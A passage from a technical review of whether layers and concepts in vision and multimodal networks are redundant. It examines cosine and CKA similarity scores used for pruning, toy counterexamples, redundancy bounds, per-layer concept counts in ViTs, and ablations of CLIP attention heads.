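The scores identify contributions that matter to the model's decisions. When Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring contribution to the last MLP's output, accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet fell from 80.5% to 74.9%. Keeping only the top four of the 12 contributions left accuracy at 80.6%. On COCO, another image collection, removing the top contribution reduced performance by only 0.3 percentage points.

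Because the target is the MLP's own output, the method doesn't have to account for anything that only passes along the stream. In this respect it is better suited than an SAE on the stream to finding concepts that a layer writes again. It is less reliable for identifying where those concepts came from, because the code z_3 describes everything in the stream when it reaches layer 3's MLP, including concepts from layers 1 and 2. A high score for layer 3 therefore doesn't mean that the concept originated there. The method also leaves out the attention sublayers' updates, so it misses any copies that attention heads write.

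A comparison with ordinary transcoders, which use only the target layer's own input, casts further doubt on the division of credit between layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all 12 MLPs in the smaller CLIP model and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 61.7% for the intact model. When they replaced the outputs only for the class token, an extra token that summarises the image, accuracy was 61.7% with cross-layer transcoders and 61.4% with ordinary ones. When they replaced the outputs for all tokens, it was 51.1% with cross-layer transcoders and 53.9% with ordinary ones. Access to earlier layers thus made little difference in the first case and slightly reduced accuracy in the second. This makes sense if the stream delivers the earlier layers' information to the later MLP anyway. Stripes from layer 3 are then present in the inputs to the MLPs of both layer 3 and layer 8, and the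 cross-layer transcoder can use either layer's code to reconstruct layer 8's output.

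## What do similarity scores for whole layers show?

Researchers who want to remove layers usually rely on a single number for how similar the activations are at two points in the network. This takes much less work than finding particular concepts, which requires a word list, a clustering step or a trained dictionary. They call a layer redundant if its output closely resembles its input or another layer's output. The two most common scores are the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output and linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). Neither measures whether layers duplicate concepts, and both can be close to 1 for a layer that is the network's only source of a concept.

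### Cosine similarity between input and output

Write h_{ℓ,i} for token i's vector in the residual stream after layer ℓ. The score for layer ℓ is an average over all N tokens in a sample of images or texts:

cos_ℓ = (1/N) Σ_i (h_{ℓ−1,i} · h_{ℓ,i}) / (‖h_{ℓ−1,i}‖ ‖h_{ℓ,i}‖)

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) used one minus this average, which they call Block Influence, to choose which layers to delete from language models. They interpret a low Block Influence as a sign that the layer hardly transforms its input and so matters less. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, describes the score as a widely adopted baseline. Computing it for every layer takes one pass of the data through the network, whereas deleting each of L layers in turn and measuring the damage takes L + 1 passes.

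A toy network with two coordinates shows what the score can miss. The first coordinate separates animals from clothing. A "stripes layer" then uses attention to write information about stripes from other tokens to the second coordinate. Next, a "rotation layer" rotates every vector by 90 degrees.

| Photograph | Before both layers | After the stripes layer | After the rotation layer |
|---|---|---|---|
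| Zebra | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | (−1, 10) |
| Horse | (10, 0) | (10, −1) | (1, 10) |
| Striped shirt | (−10, 0) | (−10, 1) | (−1, −10) |
| Plain shirt | (−10, 0) | (−10, −1) | (1, −10) |

For each photograph, the cosine between the stripes layer's input and output is 10/√101, or about 0.995. A pruning method based on cosine would rank this layer among the first to remove. But the layer is the only source of stripes, so it doesn't duplicate another layer. Without it, the zebra and the horse have the same vector, and any decision that depends on the second coordinate is lost.

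A layer can also get a low similarity score without adding a new concept. Suppose the stream holds 1 unit of stripes and 10 of grass, and a layer adds 10 more units of stripes. The vector goes from (1, 10) to (11, 10), and the cosine similarity is only 0.74, although the stream already contained stripes. The score depends on the size and angle of the update relative to the stream, not on whether the concepts in the update are new.

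The similarity score also depends on how long the stream vector has become. Most language models, and many ViTs, normalise a copy of the stream before each sublayer uses it, a design called pre-norm. Men and colleagues observed that pre-norm raises the similarity between a layer's input and output, and took this as a sign that deep layers may contribute little. But some of the high cosine in late layers results from their position alone, through the effect Gahtan and colleagues derived for accumulated streams.

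Averaging can also hide a large change to a few tokens. A ViT that cuts a 224-pixel-wide image into 16-pixel squares has 196 image tokens. If a layer rotated two of their vectors by 90 degrees and left the other 194 unchanged, its average cosine similarity would still be 0.99, even if those two tokens covered the only striped object in the picture.

Another objection, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *SimDiff*, is that cosine ignores the size of a change, so a layer that doubles every vector scores exactly 1. They suspect this is one reason why pruning by cosine alone makes some language models collapse abruptly, and they add a second term, such as the average squared length of the update. This wouldn't protect the stripes layer from pruning, though, because its update is short and barely lowers the cosine.

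Similarity scores can understate a layer's importance because a small update can have large effects later on. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in Gemma-3-12B, a language model with 48 layers. From roughly layer 20 to layer 28, the states entering and leaving each layer have high cosine similarity. Yet removing one of these layers multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by up to 20. Gemma's next-token predictions also first become readable from the residual stream in this region.

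To correct for this, they multiply a layer's input and output by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that depth affects the final residual stream, and then take the cosine. Suppose the toy network's later layers amplify the second coordinate 20 times. The zebra's change from (10, 0) to (10, 1) becomes a change from (10, 0) to (10, 20), and the cosine drops from 0.995 to 0.45. The adjusted score is a better guide to a layer's effect on the output, but it is still one number for the whole update and doesn't show whether another layer writes the same concept.

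### Linear CKA

Cosine similarity compares two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so it only makes sense when both layers use the same coordinates. Linear CKA avoids this by comparing how each layer arranges a set of inputs. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for another layer. After subtracting each column's mean,

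CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought the score to neural networks, explain it in terms of pairs of inputs. The matrix XXᵀ has an entry for every pair, which is large when the first layer gives the two inputs similar vectors, and YYᵀ has the same for the second layer. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. A value of 1 means that the two layers arrange the inputs identically, apart from a rotation and a change of overall scale.

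Ignoring rotations is useful for comparing separate networks, which may represent the same information in different coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten CNNs of the same design from different random starts and tried to match each layer with its counterpart in another network. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with CKA, but only 45.4% of the time with the best of the other kinds of score.

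For pruning, the same property is a serious weakness, because later layers have weights suited to particular coordinates. The rotation layer in the toy network has a cosine of 0 for every vector and a CKA of exactly 1. Suppose the next layer identifies stripes from the first coordinate, where −1 means striped and 1 means plain. If the rotation layer is deleted, the first coordinate is 10 for both animals and −10 for both shirts, so the next layer classifies every animal as plain and every shirt as striped. The rotation layer moves "striped" to a new direction without making a second copy of it, and its output still depends entirely on the stripes layer. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly distinguishes preserving the geometry, which a high CKA indicates, from being an identity mapping, which it does not indicate.

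CKA is also misleading for the stripes layer. The CKA between the layer's input and output over the four photographs is 0.99995, even higher than the cosine, because linear CKA weights each direction by the variance along it in both layers. In the toy network, the variance between animals and clothing is 100 times the variance between striped and plain, and CKA in effect squares this ratio. A concept can therefore have almost no effect on the score even when it is essential to a decision.

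A low CKA does not rule out duplication either. Suppose two layers each represent ten uncorrelated concepts of equal strength, but share only stripes. Their CKA is 0.1, even though the stripes concept is duplicated exactly. Duplicates within a layer also distort the score. If both layers represent just stripes and grass, but the second has ten identical neurons for stripes and one for grass, CKA is 0.77 instead of 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that raw linear CKA need not be close to 1 even when the represented functions agree exactly.

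The choice of inputs can also distort similarity scores. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes an experiment with two identical sets of activations. Moving the vector of a single input in one set lowered CKA to almost zero, although the classes remained as easy to separate as before. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the usual estimator of CKA can inflate the score when there are few inputs, and that a corrected estimator removes the inflation.

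CKA can still help to find layers that add nothing, particularly alongside another test. Kornblith and colleagues made a plain CNN eight times deeper by repeating its layers, which hurt its accuracy. More than half of the deeper network's layers were very similar to the last layer, as measured by CKA. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and the classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The classifiers are stronger evidence than CKA because they directly test whether the later layers make the classes easier to separate.

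Their results for a residual network, ResNet-62, are weaker evidence of duplication. The activations after each residual addition resembled one another, but the activations inside the layers did not. We would expect this if much of the similarity between layers came from the residual stream they share rather than from repeated computation.

### What a small change guarantees

A score computed from activations could still be useful if a small enough change in them guaranteed that a layer didn't matter. Hartman and colleagues try to establish such guarantees by relating geometric and functional redundancy to two other kinds, proximal and informational. In the table, X_{ℓ−1} and X_ℓ are the states before and after a layer, ρ is a distance such as one minus the cosine, Z is the correct answer to the task, and ε and t are small thresholds.

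| Kind of redundancy | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | E[ρ(X_{ℓ−1}, X_ℓ)] < ε | The states are close on average |
| Proximal | P[ρ(X_{ℓ−1}, X_ℓ) < t] ≥ 1 − ε | Nearly all the states are within t of each other |
| Functional | E[‖E[Z given X_ℓ] − E[Z given X_{ℓ−1}]‖²] < ε | The best predictions of the answer are nearly the same |
| Informational | H(X_ℓ given X_{ℓ−1}) < ε | The earlier state almost determines the later one (H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty) |

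Proximal redundancy implies geometric redundancy if distances lie between 0 and 1. If a share p of the states moves further than t, the average distance is at most t + (1 − t)p. With t = 0.05 and p = 3%, this bound is about 0.08. Cosine distance can reach 2, so the bound requires that no layer turns a vector by more than a right angle.

Inferring functional redundancy from geometric redundancy requires vectors of length 1 as well as smooth predictions, and the stripes layer shows how little the resulting bound, 2(α² + β²)ε, may guarantee. The best prediction of whether a photograph shows stripes is always 0.5 before the layer and either 0 or 1 after it, so the squared difference is 0.25. The average cosine distance is about 0.005, which makes ε about 0.01. After scaling, the zebra and the horse are 0.2 apart, so the prediction has to change from 0 to 1 over that distance, a rate of 5 per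 unit. With α = 5 and β = 0, the bound is 0.5. The theorem therefore holds even though removing the layer changes the best prediction from a certain 0 or 1 to 0.5.

To check that the theorem's constants are reasonable in practice, Hartman and colleagues estimated how strongly the layers of three multimodal models can amplify a change. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, all the estimates were below 25, which they consider relatively small. This check is indirect, because the theorem's constants describe the best prediction of the answer, not the layers. A constant of 25 would also be far too large to give a useful bound. With an average cosine distance of 0.025, the bound would be 62.5, but the squared difference for a yes-or-no answer coded as 0 or 1 can't exceed 1.

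The other route goes through informational redundancy. If most states are close, Fano's inequalities limit how uncertain the later state can be given the earlier one, though the limit isn't always low enough to be useful. Informational redundancy in turn implies functional redundancy if the answer has a limited range, the earlier state adds no information about the answer once the later state is known, and the states take discrete values (or at least have a bounded probability density).

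For whole layers, however, informational redundancy is almost meaningless. A layer computes its output from its input by a fixed rule, so the complete input determines the complete output, however much the layer transforms it. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that the notion is "not very meaningful" for skipping layers and find it more useful for asking whether one token predicts another.

Functional redundancy has a related problem, because it assumes the best possible predictor for each state. The rotation layer satisfies the definition perfectly for every task, since the predictor for the earlier state can apply the rotation itself, but the toy network fails without that layer. Any layer whose input can be recovered from its output also satisfies the definition. A version of the theorem for imperfect predictors fitted to data doesn't solve this, because each state still has its own predictor.

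Hartman and colleagues also prove a bound for a network that actually skips layers. If the vision tokens of a multimodal model bypass the first L layers, the output changes by at most

μ((L − 1)ε + δ(λ^L − 1)/(λ − 1))

Here ε is the most that one layer changes the vision states, and δ is the most that those states affect the text within a layer. λ limits how much a text layer can amplify an error, and μ limits how much the remaining network can. With λ = 2 and L = 8, δ is already multiplied by 255. Close vision states are therefore not enough, because their influence on the text and the amplification of errors must also be weak.

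### Geometry and accuracy under pruning

Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, tested how closely changes in a network's geometry match changes in its function as it loses weights. They set a growing share of the smallest weights to zero in CNNs, ViTs and the image encoders of multimodal models. At each stage they compared the original network with the pruned version on 2,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. They measured geometric similarity as the CKA between the two versions' activations, averaged over layers.

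The functional measure was a barrier between the two versions. If θ is the list of the original weights and θ_s the list after pruning, the networks with weights

(1 − a)θ + aθ_s

form a straight path from the original (a = 0) to the pruned version (a = 1). The barrier is the drop in accuracy along this path. The term usually refers to a rise in the training loss, but Sirikova and Chan measure it in accuracy.

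As more weights were pruned, the barrier in every model began to rise before CKA began to fall, and it changed far more sharply. The gap was particularly large in the ViTs, where with 40% of the weights removed, the barrier exceeded a 40% drop in accuracy while CKA remained above 0.7. Sirikova and Chan conclude that functional equivalence is more fragile than the geometry of the representations. The weighting in CKA may explain this. Pruning may preserve the broad arrangement, with animals in one region and vehicles in another, while destroying the finer differences that separate one breed of dog from another.

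The slopes should be compared with care because the two measures have different units. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of anything survived. The barrier may also largely reflect the pruned network's own loss of accuracy, since the path ends at that network. Still, CKA could clearly be high despite severe damage, even though each layer was compared with its own pruned version, where one would expect geometry to be most informative. Comparing two different layers of one network is harder still because their coordinates are incompatible.

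The experiment removed individual weights rather than whole layers, so it doesn't show how often a high CKA would mislead someone choosing layers to delete. CKA and accuracy fell together as pruning progressed, so a large drop in CKA is a reasonable warning of damage, but a CKA that stays high is much weaker evidence that the network still works.

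## Do the deeper layers of vision networks repeat concepts?

In several kinds of image model, neighbouring deep layers group images in similar ways. But the number of distinct concepts grows with depth, and duplicates within a layer become rarer. There is much less evidence that deep layers compute the same concept independently of one another, as they would need to for one layer to back up another.

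### Distinct concepts in each layer

The most detailed counts come from Dorszewski and colleagues, who labelled 768 neurons (MLP outputs) in each of the 12 layers of four ViTs, using activations recorded on 113,305 images. The models share a design but differ in their training. They are a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learned to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The cut-off for reliable labels averaged 0.17 in three of the models and 0.21 in DINOv2, and left between 309 and 331 neurons per layer, depending on the model.

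Colours are the main category of concept in the first layer but have almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials occur mainly in early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominate later. The last layer therefore repeats few of the first layer's concepts. The categories follow the same order in ResNet-50, a CNN that Dorszewski and colleagues included for comparison.

A check that doesn't use labels gave broadly similar results. Dorszewski and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings to score the visual complexity of the five images that activate each neuron most. Average complexity rose with depth in every ViT except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again at the end.

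Early layers had fewer than 100 distinct concepts and late layers about twice as many. Since the number of labelled neurons hardly changes with depth, this gives a rough figure for duplication within a layer:

| Depth | Labelled neurons | Distinct concepts | Neurons per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | about 320 | fewer than 100 | more than 3.2 |
| Late layers | about 320 | up to about 200 | 1.6 or more |

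Neurons are distributed very unevenly among concepts, which the averages don't show. Some concepts in the first layer have 10 to 20 neurons each, while concepts in later layers usually have one or two. The supervised ViT tended to have the most distinct concepts and MAE the fewest. DINOv2 didn't follow the steady rise and instead had a small decrease across the early layers and a sharp increase in the last.

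Part of the difference may come from English vocabulary. Dorszewski and colleagues' final labels include only 45 words for colours but 449 for objects and machines. If a layer had 100 colour neurons, at least 55 would have to repeat another neuron's label, even if each responded to a slightly different shade. Early layers may therefore contain fewer true duplicates than the ratio of 3.2 suggests.

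Each count covers a single layer, but together they imply some repetition between layers. If the supervised ViT's count rises evenly from 90 to 180, its 12 layer counts add up to 12 × 135 = 1,620. The labels of all the models together include only 1,450 different words, so at least 170 of the 1,620 must repeat a word from another layer of the same model. The true number is probably higher, because a single model is unlikely to use all 1,450 words. This calculation can't show whether the repeats are in neighbouring or distant layers.

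Duplication also depends on any further training a model receives. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the ViTs, meaning they trained them further on a narrower task. The two tasks were distinguishing 200 species of bird and distinguishing 8 types of blood cell. After fine-tuning, late layers generally had fewer distinct concepts. If the number of labelled neurons stayed about the same, each remaining concept must have had more neurons on average, so a specialised model may have more duplicates within its late layers than the general model it came from.

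### A break in the middle of the network

Vielhaben and colleagues also found more concepts in later layers, but they counted clusters of image tokens instead of labels. They studied a supervised ViT, CLIP, MAE and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Their alignment score measures how much two layers agree on which tokens belong together. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, the layers form two blocks, split between layers 6 and 7, and agree more within a block than across the split.

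At layer 7, the number of clusters starts to rise faster, and the clusters match ImageNet's classes much better and depend less on where in the image a token is. At layer 6, the clusters mostly represent structures, shapes and parts of objects. DINO and MAE share the concept of zebra stripes at this depth, for example. By layer 11, the clusters in these models are closer to kinds of things, such as dogs. So a concept at layer 8 is more likely to have a close match at layer 10 than at layer 3.

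The supervised ViT has its main break later, between layers 9 and 10, where the match with ImageNet's classes suddenly improves and the number of clusters jumps. Vielhaben and colleagues interpret this as concepts separating into the classes the model learned to distinguish. However, the compression step before clustering distorts this model's activations much more from layer 8 onwards, so the break's exact position is less certain than in the other three models.

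The alignment score may also overstate the similarity of late layers. With clusters that don't overlap, it is the share of token pairs that both layers group together or both separate. Two unrelated groupings into 10 equal clusters would match on 82% of pairs. With 100 clusters, they would match on 98%, because both would separate almost every pair. Vielhaben and colleagues use graded memberships, which change these numbers, but a similar bias could make late layers look more alike just because they have more concepts.

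The training objective affects how the late concepts are arranged as well as when they appear. At layer 11, CLIP, DINO and MAE place related concepts near one another, with dogs clearly separated from the rest. DINO and MAE also group parts of the human body, such as necks, shoulders and legs. The supervised model's concepts are less organised by meaning. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that pushing similar concepts apart might help a classifier tell them apart. This is another reason to be careful with duplicate counts based on distance. Two dog concepts could count as duplicates in DINO, while a pair equally distinct in meaning could count as separate concepts in the supervised model.

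### Concepts within one class

The results of Kowal and colleagues appear to contradict this growth with depth. They analysed every layer of two CNNs, VGG-16 and MobileNetV3, and a transformer, MViT. In all three, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, about 30–40% of the way through the network, then fell to about two in the final layer, typically the object and its background.

Kowal and colleagues find fewer concepts in deeper layers probably because they count the concepts for one class of images at a time. Suppose 1,000 classes share the same 20 concepts in a middle layer, and each class has two concepts of its own in the last layer. The count for any one class falls from 20 to 2, while the count across all classes rises from 20 to 2,000. Their method's top-down segmentation may also contribute, since it gives lower layers more and smaller pieces to sort into concepts.

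Their graphs also show that a recurring concept can be a refinement rather than a repeat. For tow trucks, layer 8 of VGG-16 has separate concepts for wheels and asphalt, which layer 9 combines into a wheel on the road. VGG-16 has no residual connections, so layer 9 receives only the output of layer 8. In such a network, a layer must use the previous layer's output to recompute any concept the two share, so it can't serve as a backup for that layer.

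Duplication is easier to find within one layer, but the hundred or more dog neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in a ResNet-50's penultimate layer are weak evidence even of that. They make up about 5% of the layer's 2,048 neurons, and ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, so one neuron per breed would already produce a count this large.

Dreyer and colleagues also compared redundancy scores, which measure how similar neurons are in meaning rather than function, for the penultimate layers of several networks. Larger and wider networks, such as ResNet-101, had higher scores, perhaps because they have room for spare neurons. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the neurons of a VGG-13 more redundant, presumably because a network with spare copies is less vulnerable to missing units. But dropout had little effect on redundancy in ResNet-34 and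 ResNet-50. Adding a penalty on activations during training reduced redundancy.

### Similarity between whole layers

Much of the belief that deep layers are repetitive comes from comparisons of whole layers. In 2021 Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith described "block structure" in very deep or very wide CNNs, a long run of consecutive layers whose representations are nearly the same according to CKA. They traced it to one dominant direction of variation that the layers preserve and pass on. Since linear CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, such layers could still differ in many concepts that account for less of it.

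In the same year, Raghu, Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues found that representations were more uniform from layer to layer in ViTs than in CNNs. Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, cite this result as evidence of significant redundancy across depth. The result seems to conflict with the CNN results, where similarity was concentrated in a block. It also fits poorly with the break that Vielhaben and colleagues found in the middle of three ViTs, and with the steady change in labels from colours to objects.

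The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. The residual stream carries earlier layers' outputs forward, which makes it similar from one layer to the next. Vielhaben and colleagues and Dorszewski and colleagues both measured MLP outputs instead. A network's residual stream can therefore be similar across layers even if its MLPs add different concepts at different depths.

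Redundancy also varies between models. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* cites some studies that found highly similar deep layers in some ViTs, and others that found the pattern of similarity varied with architecture, pretraining and model size. The paper itself examines a family of transformers that reconstruct camera positions and 3D scenes from several photographs, where most of the layers that can be deleted with little harm are early ones. It is therefore not safe to assume that a new model will have block structure or uniform similarity, and results from a supervised ViT-Base may not apply to a larger or self-supervised one.

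### Where neighbouring layers differ

A more practical way to compare layers is by which images a classifier gets right using each layer's output. Di Salvo and colleagues did this for a 12-layer DINOv2. Without changing the model, they trained a small classifier on the class token from each layer for each of 16 datasets. From their counts, one can calculate how often the classifiers for the last two layers were both right or both wrong.

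| Dataset | Classes | Both right or both wrong | Only layer 12 right | Only layer 11 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 97.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| PCAM (tissue images) | 2 | 93.1% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 89.9% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.0% | 21.3% | 2.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 73.0% | 23.6% | 3.4% |

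Classifiers on layers 11 and 12 perform almost equally well on easy tasks, but on ImageNet the figures imply accuracies of about 59% for layer 11 and 78% for layer 12. Layer 12, the last layer, may be computing new information about the classes, or it may be rearranging existing information into a form that a small classifier can use. In either case, it does more than repeat the previous layer's output.

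Less often, an earlier layer does better than a later one, and this occurs on every dataset. Of 50,000 ImageNet images, the classifier for layer 11 was right on 989 that the classifiers for layers 10 and 12 both got wrong. There were 577 such images for layer 9 and only 60 for layer 6. The early layers contributed more on EuroSAT, where the classifier for layer 1 was right on 1,154 images that the one for layer 2 got wrong. Some simple information about colour or texture may be easier to read before later layers transform it.

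Di Salvo and colleagues summarise these differences with a recovery rate, the share of the last layer's errors that at least one earlier layer gets right:

recovery rate = (a_any − a_last) / (100 − a_last)

Here a_last is the last layer's accuracy in percent, and a_any is the percentage of images that at least one layer gets right. On CIFAR-100, the last classifier was wrong on 948 of 10,000 images, and all 12 classifiers were wrong on 528 of those. At least one earlier classifier was right on the other 420, or 44% of the last classifier's errors. Across the 16 datasets, this share ranged from 18% to 76%.

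The higher rates are weaker evidence than the lower ones because random guessing could produce similar rates. If 11 classifiers guessed at random among 10 classes, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.9¹¹ = 69% of the images that the last layer missed. The actual rates were 67% for CIFAR-10 and 69% for EuroSAT. Real classifiers aren't random and their errors overlap, so this isn't a proper baseline, but it shows how easily 11 attempts can include a correct one when there are few classes. Random guessing would recover only about 10% with CIFAR-100's 100 classes and 1% with ImageNet's 1,000, compared with actual rates of 44% and 18%. ImageNet's rate, although the lowest in the study, is therefore some of its better evidence that earlier layers contain useful information.

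Even there, some differences may come from the classifiers, since two classifiers trained on the same layer from different random starts would also disagree on some images. Training a second classifier on layer 12 would give a baseline for the disagreement between the layer 11 and layer 12 classifiers.

Di Salvo and colleagues argue that the layers act as correlated but slightly different readings of one shared signal. In support, they found that recovery was higher on datasets where the layers' outputs were more alike on images that both layers got wrong (the correlation between recovery rate and average cosine distance was −0.77). The number of classes could also explain part of this result. With only two classes, two wrong classifiers must have chosen the same answer, so their outputs look alike, and recovery is also easy.

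Their other result is harder to explain by chance. A larger classifier given the class tokens of all 12 layers averaged 91.4% over the 16 datasets, compared with 89.5% for the best single layer. On the nine harder datasets, the combined classifier scored 85.6% with all the layers and 85.3% with only the later half. The deep layers therefore contain most of the useful information, but no single one of them provides it all in an equally usable form. If the deep layers were exact copies, combining them would add nothing.

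This finding is compatible with much duplication, because two layers could share most of their concepts and differ in a few that determine how difficult images are classified. Two classifiers can also agree because they use the same information carried between layers in the class token.

### Concepts that move during training

The layer at which a concept appears can change during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained SAEs on the class token at every layer of a ViT and at many points in its training. They define migration as a change in the layer at which a feature is most detectable. Features migrated mainly early in training, and more often towards earlier layers than towards deeper ones. Deeper layers stabilised sooner and more firmly than shallow ones. The size of the training dataset had little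 effect on most of the measures.

To follow a feature across layers or training stages, Järve and colleagues compare the order in which it ranks a set of images. They calculate one score by applying the original SAE to the new layer or stage, and another by finding the best match in a separate SAE trained there. Keeping the higher score lets them recognise a feature whose direction has changed, but it also makes false matches more likely, because a large dictionary contains many candidates and one may rank the images similarly by chance.

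A feature can also appear to move when it has actually spread. Järve and colleagues summarise its position as an average of layers, weighted towards those where it is easier to detect. Suppose a "stripes" feature is detectable only at layer 9, but later in training is equally detectable at layers 3 and 9. The average falls from 9 to 6, although the feature never left layer 9 and isn't detectable at layer 6. They also calculate how widely a feature is spread over the layers. This rises from 0 to 3 in the example, which distinguishes it from a true move. Their examples include features that stay local and features that spread over several layers.

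Spread resembles duplication, but carry-over could also produce it. Once layer 3 has learned to write stripes to the class token, layer 9 might keep writing its own version, or it might stop because that version is no longer needed. A detector on the class token could find stripes at layer 9 in either case. The study is therefore good evidence that features become readable at different depths during training, but it doesn't show that training creates or removes copies.

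### Similar features and repeated computation

There is fairly strong evidence that neighbouring deep layers have similar features in ViTs of this size. In the sanity check by Vielhaben and colleagues, a layer's closest match was usually a neighbouring layer, for both the class token and image tokens. For the class token, this was true of 75% to 100% of layers, depending on the model. Since these matches are between MLP outputs, later MLPs seem to encode many of the same groups of images as their neighbours.

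That is repeated computation in a limited sense. The later MLP may work from the same image information as the earlier one, or it may work from the earlier one's result. The links that Kowal and colleagues traced suggest that building on the earlier result is common, though they don't rule out some independent copies. In ViTs, the best candidates for independent copies are matching MLP outputs on the same side of the mid-network break. Removing the earlier output would test whether the later one still appears without it.

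## Are concepts and layers redundant in multimodal transformers?

Redundancy differs between contrastive models such as CLIP and generative models such as LLaVA. In CLIP's image encoder, attention heads in several late layers can share a concept label, yet removing the heads with the clearest concepts usually does the most damage. In generative models, removing some layers of the language model reduces performance only modestly, but random deletions harm these models more than text-only ones. Generative models also use a lot of computation on image tokens that no longer matter, which is a different kind of redundancy from an unneeded layer.

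### Concept labels for CLIP's attention heads

Each attention head adds its own term to the residual stream, so researchers can label what a head writes separately from what the stream carries past it. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, did this for the last four layers of six CLIP image encoders. Their Concept Consistency Score (CCS) measures how well a single concept describes a head:

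1. TextSpan, an earlier method by Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt, finds five text descriptions for the head. It looks for descriptions whose directions in CLIP's shared image-text space account for much of the variation in the head's output.
2. ChatGPT proposes one label for the five descriptions, guided by five hand-labelled examples.
3. Three other language models judge whether each description fits the label. The score is the number of descriptions, from 0 to 5, that all three accept.

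One head scored 5 for "People", with descriptions such as "A photo of a woman" and "Image with three people". A head labelled "Professions" scored at most 1, because its descriptions included Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race and a leg. Between 17% and 33% of the heads scored 5, depending on the model. One author also rated 100 descriptions by hand to check the judges, and mostly agreed with them.

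Madasu and colleagues then switched off either all the heads that scored 5 (high) or all those that scored 0 or 1 (low), without retraining. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 in percent. In the model names, B and L are sizes, the number is the width of an image square in pixels, and the last word is the source of the training data.

| CLIP model | Heads removed (high / low) | Intact | Without high-scoring heads | Without low-scoring heads |
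|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-32, OpenAI | 8 / 4 | 65.1 | 56.1 | 62.4 |
| B-32, DataComp | 11 / 8 | 55.0 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| B-16, OpenAI | 10 / 4 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 65.4 |
| B-16, LAION | 13 / 6 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 72.5 |
| L-14, OpenAI | 16 / 11 | 78.3 | 75.7 | 77.6 |
| L-14, LAION | 21 / 3 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 83.3 |

The high-scoring groups are larger, so this comparison is unfair, especially for the last model. A better control is to remove the same number of heads at random from outside the high-scoring group. Averaged over five draws, this did much less damage, so group size doesn't explain the whole effect.

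A low score doesn't make a head redundant, though. On CIFAR-10, removing the low-scoring heads hurt accuracy more than removing the high-scoring ones in three of the six models. In the LAION version of B-16, removing six low-scoring heads reduced accuracy from 82.8% to 75.4%, while removing 13 high-scoring heads reduced it only to 78.9%. A head with a low score may hold several useful concepts, or one that the available descriptions don't capture.

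The labels also give some evidence of duplication across layers. In OpenAI's L-14 model, nine of the 16 high-scoring heads are labelled "Locations", and they occur in all four layers. But the label is so broad that two heads with it could recognise entirely different places. One such head in another model has descriptions mentioning Monument Valley, Andorra and Fiji. The heads could also depend on the same source. If an earlier layer has identified a photograph as showing Fiji, several later heads may just be copying that result to the class token.

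Removing all the high-scoring heads from OpenAI's L-14 lowered its accuracy on Country-211, a test of recognising where a photograph was taken, from 31.9% to 23.2%, a relative loss of 27%. In OpenAI's B-16, where only one high-scoring head is labelled "Locations", accuracy fell from 22.8% to 10.7%, a loss of 53%. Madasu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust because their representations are more redundant or more distributed. The labels give this some support, since four moderately consistent "Locations" heads remained in L-14 and only one in B-16. However, Madasu and colleagues didn't remove the location heads one at a time and then together to test whether one compensates for the loss of another.

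They also tested whether the high-scoring heads contribute to social bias. They gave the models neutral prompts naming 104 occupations and measured MaxSkew, which is high when one group is strongly over-represented among the best-matching faces. On FairFace, a collection of labelled faces, removing the high-scoring heads from OpenAI's B-16 lowered the race skew from 64.6 to 55.6 and the gender skew from 40.2 to 38.2. Most of the other changes were smaller, and in OpenAI's L-14 the race skew rose slightly, from 59.3 to 59.8. The reported results don't include a comparison with removing other heads, so some of the reduction may come from the models becoming generally worse at matching faces to occupations.

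### Harmful heads and redundant heads

If removing a head reduces bias or improves accuracy, the head was affecting the output, so it wasn't redundant. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed one head at a time in the 12-layer, 144-head image encoder of a Chinese version of CLIP and measured how well the model found the right image for a caption. Their measure, mean recall, averages the shares of captions for which the right image is among the top 1, 5 and 10 results.

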